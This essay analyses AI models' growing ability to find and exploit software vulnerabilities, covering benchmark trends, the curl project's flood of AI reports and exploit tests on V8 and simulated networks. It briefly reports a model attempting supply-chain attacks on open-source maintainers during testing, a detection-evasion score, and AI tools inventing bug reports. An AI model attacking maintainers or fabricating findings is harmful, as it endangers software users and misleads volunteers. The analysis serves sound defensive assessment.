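Maintainers had a similar experience. Greg Kroah-Hartman's remark that "the world switched" predates the Mythos announcement. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" but said Anthropic's recent ones were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. Penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner and found that one was invalid and 11 duplicated known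 issues or other findings.

If each report takes an hour to check, a maintainer would spend about fifty hours per real flaw at Heelan's ratio and about one hour at the ratio for Anthropic's scanner. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the scanner can test suspected flaws by running the program. But somewhere between them, reports become worth reading, and a maintainer would experience that as a sudden change even if the models had improved by the same amount every month.

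### Scores over time

Language models' scores on CyberGym rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic describes the task as finding vulnerabilities, although CyberGym gives the agent a description of each one. Epoch AI lists Opus 4.6 at 74%, so most of the rise came before Mythos Preview.

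Percentage scores can make steady progress look sudden. If most tasks in a test are about equally hard, a small improvement can take a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. When scores are already close to the maximum, even a much better model gains only a few points. Epoch AI puts CyberGym's practical ceiling at about 95%, so the small gains since February are poor evidence that progress has slowed.

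Anthropic's own crash test leaves more room for higher scores. The company runs its models from about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash in each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of what the program does next. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 combined, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

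Mythos Preview caused two to four times as many basic crashes as Opus 4.6, depending on whether the older model's tier-1 figure includes its tier-2 crashes. Each model had one run per starting point, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. This result, published by the company that sells Mythos Preview, is the best published evidence that the model itself was better at finding flaws.

Giving each model the same number of runs doesn't mean spending the same amount on each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that Mythos Preview costs $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.6. For the same money, Anthropic could have run Opus 4.6 about five times from each starting point, if the runs were equally long. The extra runs might have closed much of the gap in basic crashes, but they would probably have helped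 less at the highest severity tiers, where Opus 4.6 had almost no successes.

Models from other companies improved over the same period. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Forescout tested 50 models, including open-source models and some from criminal markets. A year earlier, 55% of models had failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% had failed at building exploits. In 2026, every model completed the research tasks, and half could build a working exploit unaided. Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 performed best.

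Forescout's experience suggests that the progress was real, though the company sells protection against attacks and passing a basic task doesn't make a model good at hard ones. Its researchers used such models to find four zero-days in one widely used networking program, including one in code they had already examined by hand.

### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI merged about fifteen security benchmarks into one index to compare models that were tested on different ones. The leading scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

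Early comparisons suggested that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI explains that some testers had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing members received was much stronger. Several of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, and newer ones with harder tasks showed a wider gap.

The index mostly measures the ability to build exploits. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four tests of exploits and simulated attacks. One of the four also requires a model to first find the flaw in source code. It uses 405 smart contracts, small programs that hold money on the Ethereum network, all of which thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview broke into every contract that Anthropic tested it on. The thefts were public, so the model's training data may include reports of some of them.

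Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give more recent scores on the index.

| Model | Type | Date given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | Closed, restricted | April 2026 | 165 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Best open-weight score in October 2026 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Joint best in October 2026 | 171 |

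If the earlier trend had continued, the best models would not have reached Mythos Preview's score until about November. By October, two newer models were already six points above it, so the jump was not followed by a long pause while the trend caught up. Either models are now improving faster than before, or scores jumped once in April and have since risen at the old rate. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

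The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, independently reached a similar view. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the April results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as some of the largest jumps AISI has observed. AISI's tasks cover many skills besides reading source code, so these results are again stronger evidence about attacking than about finding flaws.

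### The surge in published flaws

Because no unsaturated public benchmark for discovery existed in June, Epoch AI instead counted the reported high- and critical-severity CVEs of 21 well-known organisations that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

Ordinary growth explains only a little of this increase. Submissions to the US vulnerability database grew by about 29% a year between 2020 and 2025. If the 21 organisations' figure had grown at the same rate, it would have been perhaps 25% above the 2025 average in April.

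Fixes in Firefox rose even more steeply by Anthropic's comparison. Mozilla made 271 fixes in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as over ten times the number in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The increase is only about 2.4 times if one counts all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox, though some of those may not have been vulnerabilities, and Mozilla may have fixed some in other versions.

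Mozilla was also working much harder by then. It had improved its harness between the two searches, and *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), written by an open-source maintainer, describes the Firefox 150 fixes as roughly two months of work involving more than 100 developers. But Opus 4.6 had searched Firefox first and should have found some of the easier flaws. Mythos Preview found many more among those that remained, which suggests that the extra effort doesn't fully explain the increase.

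The same problem affects all 21 organisations. Anthropic gave its partners better models and up to $100 million in credits at the same time, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme called Daybreak. After a month, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high or critical vulnerabilities. If each had cost $1,000 in model use, more than the average finding in the OpenBSD search, the total would have been about $10 million, a tenth of the credits. The credits could therefore have paid for a large surge even with a much less efficient model, but nobody had offered the same companies $100 million in credits to use Opus 4.6.

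Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. That is an increase in bugs found per month, and nobody can convert it to bugs found per dollar without knowing how much more searching the partners did each month.

Publication dates also make the trend harder to judge, because a CVE often appears weeks after someone finds the flaw. Some of April's entries probably came from earlier searches, and many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in April were still unfixed in May.

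Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain. Earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and a Mythos scan of the curl library had added little. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which are valuable improvements when checking takes more human time than searching. But Epoch AI gives little weight to Anthropic's crash tests, in which Mythos Preview beat both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.8. Those results suggest at least a moderate improvement in finding flaws too.

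Another wave of disclosures came in October 2026. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that people were calling the month "Black October" after a run of critical flaws in widely used software. He guesses that more people and resources had gone into searching and patching. If he is right, the October figures reflect effort as well as ability, as the spring figures do.

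### Other models on flaws that Mythos found

One way to remove the effect of spending is to give older models the same code and see what they miss. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, describes a small test of this kind. Its author suspected that Anthropic was restricting Mythos because it was expensive to run, and wanted to know whether the claims about its ability were hype. The test used nine flaws that Mythos had found, in the code from before they were fixed. Each model was told which file to examine, but not what to look for.

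GPT-5.5 found four of the nine flaws without a false alarm. A version of Google's small Gemma 4 did the same, although crashes in the test software gave it extra attempts. All the models did worse than the author had expected, even though several could identify every flaw when someone pointed them directly to it. The author came to think that some of the flaws were extremely hard to find, which gave Anthropic's claims some credence.

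The test favours Mythos because it used flaws that Mythos was already known to have found. Mythos may have needed many runs to find them, while the other models had one run each. If Mythos had a 20% chance of finding each flaw in a single run, it would find fewer than two of the nine on average under the same rules and finish behind GPT-5.5. Without Mythos's success rate per run, the result can't show which model is better.

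A different comparison comes from the maintainer of radare2, who writes as pancake. His tool, which has over a million lines of code, takes programs apart to see how they work. Early in 2026 he had access to OpenAI's Daybreak and fixed all the bugs it reported. In October he signed up for Anthropic's free scanner, and about two weeks later he received 372 more reports. He could reproduce every one and saw no false alarms. He concluded that "Mythos really did find way more".

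Here the later search had the harder job because the earlier one had already removed the flaws it found. But the later search came months afterward, so Anthropic's models were newer as well as different. Pancake also gives much of the credit to Anthropic's harness, which built the program with a sanitizer and checked each finding. He doesn't say how much either company spent. The case shows that one search can leave hundreds of flaws for the next, as one would expect from the low overlap between models in Echo's test.

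### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers benefit most once they can download a model and run it unmonitored. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry and Jaeho Lee (October 2026), uses Epoch AI's index to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, about where the best closed models had been that spring.

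The figure of six to seven months is counted back from October. According to Lambert, GLM-5.3 had been available since about early September, so it came out closer to five months after comparable closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for AI in general since January 2026, so open-weight models seem to lag slightly more in cyber security than in other skills.

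In July, AISI used release dates to put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. On the tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber security when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

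On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights about five months later, in November. AISI considers this gap broadly unchanged since July.

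The gap may be smaller for finding flaws in source code alone. In the October study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, GLM-5.3 found more confirmed flaws per run than GPT-5.5, although the index ranks GLM-5.3 slightly lower. The two models used different agent software, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits Epoch AI's view that the jump in April was larger for exploits than for discovery.

Lambert wrote in early October that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos "by all measures" and that little harm had followed, and he concluded that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. But Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. After the wave of disclosures later that month, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it.

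### Data that would separate ability from effort

The most useful missing figure is the amount of searching behind each count of flaws. Anthropic's public dashboard pools Mythos Preview's findings with those of other Claude models and gives no costs. If Anthropic listed the model, the number of runs and the money spent for each project, including searches that found nothing, readers could calculate how many confirmed flaws each model found per thousand dollars.

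The organisations in Epoch AI's count could publish when they found each flaw and which tool they used. Researchers could then compare them with similar companies that spent as much on other models but had no access to Mythos. If both groups found about the same number of extra flaws, spending would be the more likely cause of the surge.

Testers could also run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the same harness on the version of Firefox from before the April fixes. Mozilla now knows about hundreds of flaws in that code, and neither model can have read about the fixes, because both finished training before the fixes became public. The list of known flaws should include those that people and other tools found, so that it doesn't favour Mythos.

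The testers would need to raise the budget in steps and record how many flaws each model had found at each step. If Opus 4.6 eventually found nearly everything that Mythos Preview did, but at three times the cost, then spending more on the older model could have produced much of the spring surge. If Opus 4.6 levelled off at a third of the flaws however long it ran, finding the rest would have required a better model.

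## The curl project: one codebase scanned many times

Nobody has published such a test, but something similar has happened by accident at curl. Since 2025, competing AI tools have repeatedly searched its code, and the same few maintainers have judged the reports and published their decisions.

curl is small for software with about thirty billion installations. In May 2026 it had 176,000 lines of C, not counting blank ones, and its developers had written or rewritten the average line about four times. Fuzzers and static analysers had checked it for years, and outside specialists had audited it. Security Affairs' *curl flaws* reports that in 2016 five experts from the security firm Cure53 spent 20 days on the code and found 23 issues, including four high-severity vulnerabilities.

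### Invented reports and the end of the bounty

curl used to pay for vulnerability reports, and in 2025 many people sent in whatever an AI had written for them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk he gave in October, showed one example. It was polite and confident, but the function it blamed did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging record was fiction. The maintainers had to write "this isn't real" many times a day. They announced the end of the bounty in late January 2026 and stopped paying on 1 February.

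The invented reports had practically disappeared by spring, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), though some readers assumed curl was still overwhelmed by them. Ending the payments may have helped, but models were improving at the same time, and nobody can separate the two effects. At least one more invented report arrived in August, from a researcher who Stenberg thought had been badly misled by his AI.

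Some AI-assisted reports were good even in 2025. AISLE, the start-up whose small-model tests are part of the argument over harnesses, says its tool led to 24 proposed code changes and five CVEs in the months before the bounty ended.

### Hundreds of fixes before Mythos

By May 2026, the tools AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had prompted two to three hundred bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of these bugs, or roughly one in twenty, were vulnerabilities with CVE numbers.

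In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg explains what AI tools can do that older tools could not. They can detect when a comment describes one thing and the code does another. They can check code for platforms on which the project cannot run its usual analysers. They can also spot code that breaks the rules of the internet protocols curl implements or of the other libraries it calls. However, Stenberg had not seen an AI tool report a new type of vulnerability, only new examples of familiar types.

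### The Mythos scan

Anthropic offered Mythos to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed a contract for access but still didn't have it weeks later. Someone who already had the model scanned curl for him instead, and he received the report on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", though only the model had confirmed them. curl's security team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives that pointed to limitations already described in curl's documentation, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false positives.

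Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos "was primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than the tools curl had already used. He wrote that it might be a little better, but not by enough to matter much. He added that curl was only one project and that Mythos might do much better on others.

In the same post he called AI analysers "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser. He thinks all modern models are good at it, and that anyone who has time and is willing to experiment can now find security problems. He expects projects that have never used such tools to find huge numbers of flaws with Mythos or a competitor. He warns that projects that refuse to use them leave those flaws for attackers.

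Sceptics tend to quote the first half of this verdict, but the second half suggests that restricting Mythos won't keep the ability away from attackers. The evidence for the first half is also weaker. Mythos searched the code after other tools had already helped remove hundreds of bugs, and Stenberg points out that the first tools had easier ones to find. One scan can't show how Mythos would have compared if it had gone first.

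### A record release

By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg, who usually works about 50 hours a week on curl, was working more than ever and spending almost all his days on reports. In *The pressure*, he writes that his wife had for the first time expressed concern about his hours. In June he apologised to curl's contributors because the reports had kept him from reviewing their proposed changes.

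The release of 24 June fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record at the time. Stenberg lists four as medium severity and 14 as low. AISLE found six of the 18, including a flaw that could make curl use another user's password and one that had been in curl since March 2001. By AISLE's count, the AI security company with the next most finds had three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each.

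AISLE says that Stenberg's post about Mythos set off a wave of research. The post may have added to the wave but didn't start it, because Stenberg had already said in early April that reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate.

The June release also shows how much the Mythos scan missed. The scan reported no memory-safety flaws, but AISLE found three that curl fixed in June, one of medium severity. These flaws were almost certainly in the code Mythos scanned, since curl made no release between 29 April and 24 June. If Mythos found one of the 18, its recall on that set was about 6%, or slightly higher if curl had fixed some of the others before the scan.

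### A month without reports

In July the maintainers accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts. Stenberg sells these contracts, and worried companies could have bought one, but none did. No emergency came up. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he says the break may have been the project's best decision in a long while. He acknowledges that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything, but says he would be surprised if they had.

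He had expected a backlog of reports to arrive all at once in August, but only seven came in the first week. The team confirmed one of them, at low severity.

### Six finds after two empty scans

On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that only three CVEs were waiting for the next release, that Mythos could find no more flaws, and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then ran its own system, and by the next day he had 29 reports from it. The curl project accepted six as vulnerabilities, all low-severity. According to AISLE, one of the others was a false positive and the rest were valid minor bugs.

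*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) presents this as a six-to-zero win. It is a good result, and curl's maintainers, who had no stake in it, decided which findings counted. But AISLE sells the tool and would have had little reason to publicise an empty scan. The score also leaves out any flaws Mythos and Codex Security had found earlier. If a tool finds 20 flaws and the project fixes them all, the tool's next scan may well find nothing, and the tool would then lose six to zero to a rival that finds six others.

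AISLE had searched curl before, so its own earlier finds were also gone. It says it made important improvements to its product in late summer. None of the companies has published how much it spent on searching curl, so the difference could come from better technology, more effort or both.

Three weeks later, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find a flaw that curl rated high severity, the first with that rating since 2023. Stenberg reports that the team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The team did not rate it critical because an attack would be extremely difficult to carry out. The flaw was very probably already in the code in August, when Mythos, Codex Security and AISLE all failed to report it.

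The October release broke June's record for the number of vulnerabilities. The table gives the number for each release. The October figure is the total that Stenberg announced a week before the release.

| Release | Vulnerabilities | Average per 30 days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 4 | 1.9 |
| 29 April | 8 | 4.9 |
| 24 June | 18 | 9.6 |
| 2 September | 10 | 4.3 |
| 14 October | 22 | 15.7 |

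The September rate is low partly because of the July break. Counting only the days when curl accepted reports, it would be about 8.

AISLE claims 18 of the October vulnerabilities, which brings its total to 35 in a year. Stenberg confirms the total and says that no other group or person has found as many in curl. He adds that several AISLE engineers spent a lot of time on the search. AISLE uses his praise in its advertising. The AI company Cohere bought the start-up in November.

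### Accurate reports, too many of them

In his October talk, Stenberg said, based on figures from September, that few of the reports were invented and most described something real. He said AI was "great at finding bugs" but still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security. About 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received in 2026, before a large batch in November, described a bug that was not a vulnerability.

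Good reports take longer to deal with than bad ones. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report that cites an invented function, but an accurate report takes hours or days to assess when it is unclear whether the flaw is a vulnerability. The reports are often repetitive and hundreds of lines long, and different people running the same tools report the same flaw. But many reports now include a working demonstration of the problem, and producing one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's job.

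In mid-October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, compared with three or four a week a year earlier. Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October describes a week spent mostly on sorting and answering reports and fixing the problems they identified. Even at two hours each, ten reports a day would take 20 hours, and curl's security team is a small group of volunteers who also run the rest of the project.

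### Handling minor flaws in public

That week the team decided that, from 26 October, people should report low and medium severity flaws on curl's public issue tracker. Only high and critical ones would stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this a survival strategy. It does not reduce the work on each report, but it lets outsiders help assess flaws and check fixes. Researchers were already feeding each newly announced curl CVE to their models to look for similar mistakes nearby, and Stenberg would rather have that scrutiny before a release than after it.

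The drawback is that attackers can read about a minor flaw before most users have the fix. Stenberg accepts this as unfortunate but unavoidable. Someone could also post a serious flaw in public by mistake, though he says reporters almost never understate what they have found.

The team considered ignoring all low-severity flaws, but a reporter could appeal and another authority would then issue the CVE. Instead, the team raised the standard for what counts as low. Many AI reports describe strange combinations of settings that no real application would use, and Stenberg thinks giving those a CVE number doesn't benefit users.

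Under the new system, every suspected vulnerability starts with a public label marking it as awaiting assessment. The maintainers then rate it low or medium, or decide that it is only a bug. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invites anyone who disagrees with an assessment to challenge it.

### The November scan

At the end of October, curl joined Anthropic's free scanning service. On 5 November the service reported by email 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg posted the 45 publicly over several days to spare his colleagues. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's decisions.

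| Decision | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The one medium rating became low. The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability the report described.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call the bugs vulnerabilities. curl's new, higher standard explains part of the low acceptance rate, though he does not say how many of the 36 bugs would have met the old one.

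Across all projects, Anthropic's reviewers judged 94% of the findings they checked to be real. In curl, 91% of the findings were genuine mistakes in the code, but the maintainers accepted 11% as vulnerabilities. The two sets of findings differ because the reviewers concentrated on severe ones, while nearly all of curl's were minor from the start. Still, the 94% figure does not mean that 94 of every hundred reports will lead to a CVE.

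No user seems to have run into the reported problems. Two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

### Whether curl is running out of flaws

The severity of the flaws found in curl suggests that fewer serious ones remain. The 2016 audit found four high-severity flaws in 20 days. By mid-November 2026, after a year of searching by AI tools, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for 2026 and announced only one as high severity. Repeat scans with the same tool also tend to find less, as happened with Mythos and Codex Security in August.

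The totals suggest the opposite, since the 81 vulnerabilities compare with about 170 in all the years before 2026, and the rate was highest in October. More people were searching with better tools, and curl's developers were adding about 11 changes a day, some of which may have introduced new flaws. Future totals will be harder to interpret because the higher standard for low severity could lower them even if the searches find just as much.

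Only 14 of the 81 were mistakes that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented. By contrast, most published CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard for open-source software were memory flaws. Years of fuzzing had presumably removed most of curl's memory flaws but left the logic flaws, so language models had many old mistakes to find. This fits the calmer side's comparison with fuzzing but doesn't show how long the rush of discoveries will last.

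### What an empty scan means

A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that code is secure. If a program contains 20 vulnerabilities and a scan has an independent 5% chance of finding each one, the scan will find nothing about 36% of the time. Repeated runs would lower that figure, but nobody has published the number of runs for any of the curl scans.

Scans also differ in how much certainty they require before reporting a bug. Stenberg guessed that the May scan's threshold was very high, because so few of the twenty ordinary bugs it reported were false alarms. A strict filter saves maintainers time but probably discards some real vulnerabilities. The November scan reported far more and left curl's maintainers to sort the results.

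curl's own history could show how much an empty scan is worth. Between June and October it published 50 vulnerabilities, and most of them were probably already in the version released in April. If a tool that finds nothing in today's code also finds only three of the 50 in that version, its silence means very little. The test would need a model trained before the flaws became public.

### How typical curl is

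Few projects have been checked as much as curl, so the single vulnerability Mythos found in the May scan is a poor guide to what it would find in code that nobody has scanned. Mozilla found far more vulnerabilities in Firefox with the same model, though Firefox is also a much larger program.

curl's fame has the opposite effect on the number of reports. Researchers want their names on a curl CVE, and security companies want to boast of one, so people search its code far more than they would search an obscure library with the same flaws. An obscure library could have more vulnerabilities than curl and receive hardly any reports.

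Curl's maintainers are also stricter than many about what they call a vulnerability, and a project with a broader definition might have accepted many of the 36 November reports that curl treated as ordinary bugs. Curl has a lead developer who is paid to work on it full time, which other projects describing similar surges in reports often lack.

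## From finding a flaw to carrying out an attack

Even the high-severity flaw found in curl in September would have been extremely difficult to exploit. After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs a working exploit and a target that runs the vulnerable code where an outsider can reach it. The target's other defences also have to fail.

The chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose attackers can build an exploit for 20% of serious flaws, reach 30% of the systems that have them, and get past the remaining defences 25% of the time. They would succeed in 1.5% of cases, or 4.5% if a model raised the first figure to 60%. Even a model that could build an exploit for every serious flaw could not raise the total above 7.5% without also helping with the other steps.

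### Tests of exploit-building

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues report that in the Firefox test Ottenheimer criticised, Opus 4.6 built two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built 181. Nearly all of the 181 used the same two flaws, but Opus 4.6 had those flaws available too, so the comparison still shows a large improvement.

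Anthropic designed that test and ran it on its own models. Outside researchers published two harder tests in May. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 flaws that Google had already fixed in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The agent received the fix along with the source code, like an attacker who studies an update to attack people who haven't installed it. The researchers left on every protection that V8 normally has. A program checked the agent for each of 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

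The eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code and often caused a crash, but hardly ever got much further. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 with 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 was the only public model to do so, with just one flaw and only when run in OpenAI's agent software. A benchmark that counts a crash as success would not have shown most of this difference.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the same tests, reports that Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws, counting runs in which the harness prompted the model to keep going. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, and the benchmark's makers verified the results. One of the model's exploits worked almost every time, although the published exploits for that flaw were unreliable. Lee had once discussed the same plan with the person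 who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Nobody had published the plan, so the model can't simply have reproduced it from its training data.

An attacker who controls V8 does not yet control the computer. Cheng and colleagues compare control of V8 to taking over one browser tab, and an attacker would normally need further flaws to get out of it. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview once combined four flaws into an exploit that did get out, but outsiders have not been able to check the browser exploits Anthropic described in April.

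### What the protections stop

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 898 fixed flaws. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent received a crashing input and a description of the flaw, and had one attempt of up to two hours to read a secret it had no permission to see. The paper's authors include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the academic authors designed the test.

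For the main runs, the researchers turned off several standard protections. In all three groups, they disabled the random placement of code and data in memory, which makes their locations hard for an attacker to predict. In ordinary programs, they also disabled a check that stops the program after certain overflows. In V8, they disabled the sandbox that confines damage to one region of memory, and in Linux they removed a limit on which parts of the kernel ordinary users can reach. They then turned the protections back on and reran the tasks that each model had solved.

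| Model | Exploits with protections off | Exploits on the same tasks with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The protections stopped most of the exploits, but some of the drop is probably due to chance. A model that solves a task in seven out of ten tries would fail three out of ten reruns even if nothing had changed. With the protections on, Mythos Preview still produced 17 of its 38 exploits in V8 but only 25 of its 107 in ordinary programs. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 produced 22 exploits to Mythos Preview's 12 without the protections, and 8 to 3 with them.

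Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17% of the total, but many of the tasks are impossible because their flaws cannot give an attacker this kind of control. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's makers think 60–70% of the flaws are exploitable with the protections off. Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of those.

With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% of those in ExploitGym. ExploitBench contains only flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, supplies the fix, and allows several attempts. The 44% is a better guide to what an attacker can do with a carefully chosen flaw, and the 9% to what they can do with an arbitrary one.

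With the protections off, running GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for the whole set. That is roughly $260 per successful exploit, including the cost of failed attempts but not the cost of finding the flaws.

The agents often reached the secret through a different flaw from the one they were given. Mythos Preview did so in another 69 tasks and GPT-5.5 in another 90. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes, but a real attacker would. The programs were old versions, so the models may have learned about some of the other flaws in training.

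Anthropic also ran the ExploitGym trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that every model had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. The file may have contributed to Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold lead over Opus 4.6.

Cheng and colleagues also describe a newer version of Anthropic's smart-contract test. It uses 12 thefts reported after every tested model's training data ended, so memory of the thefts can't explain the results. With up to eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview broke into all of them and took $35 million in simulated money, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. However, smart contracts are short programs that anyone can reach, so they lack many of the obstacles that protect other software.

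### Newer models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since done better. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, 42.4% on ExploitGym, and 39% on a version of ExploitBench that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. If OpenAI used all 898 ExploitGym tasks and the original scoring, 42.4% would be about 380 exploits, more than twice Mythos Preview's total.

The perfect score needs careful interpretation. The security company MindFort describes OpenAI's test as 20 serious V8 flaws in real Chrome releases, so it was not the set of 41 that Lee and Brumley used. The lower score on recent flaws could mean that those flaws are harder to exploit, or that the model had learned something about the older ones in training. The 39% matters more for an attacker hoping to strike before people install a fix.

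Gooding, who writes for a security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited zero-days in a browser and an operating system during testing. According to Gooding, it is the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber security. OpenAI defines this partly as the ability to build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help.

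Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is slightly more reassuring. The model averaged 100% on tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Its score for avoiding detection barely changed, at 52% compared with the older model's 51%.

### Attacks on simulated networks

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one program or one computer. To steal a company's files or shut it down, the attacker often has to move through a network from there. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tests whether models can do this, using simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges.

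AISI's first cyber range, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a small company. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, which it did in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 never finished, but it completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, so the two models were closer than their numbers of finished attempts suggest.

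AISI warned at the time that real networks would often be harder to attack. The range had no defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. The result therefore showed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

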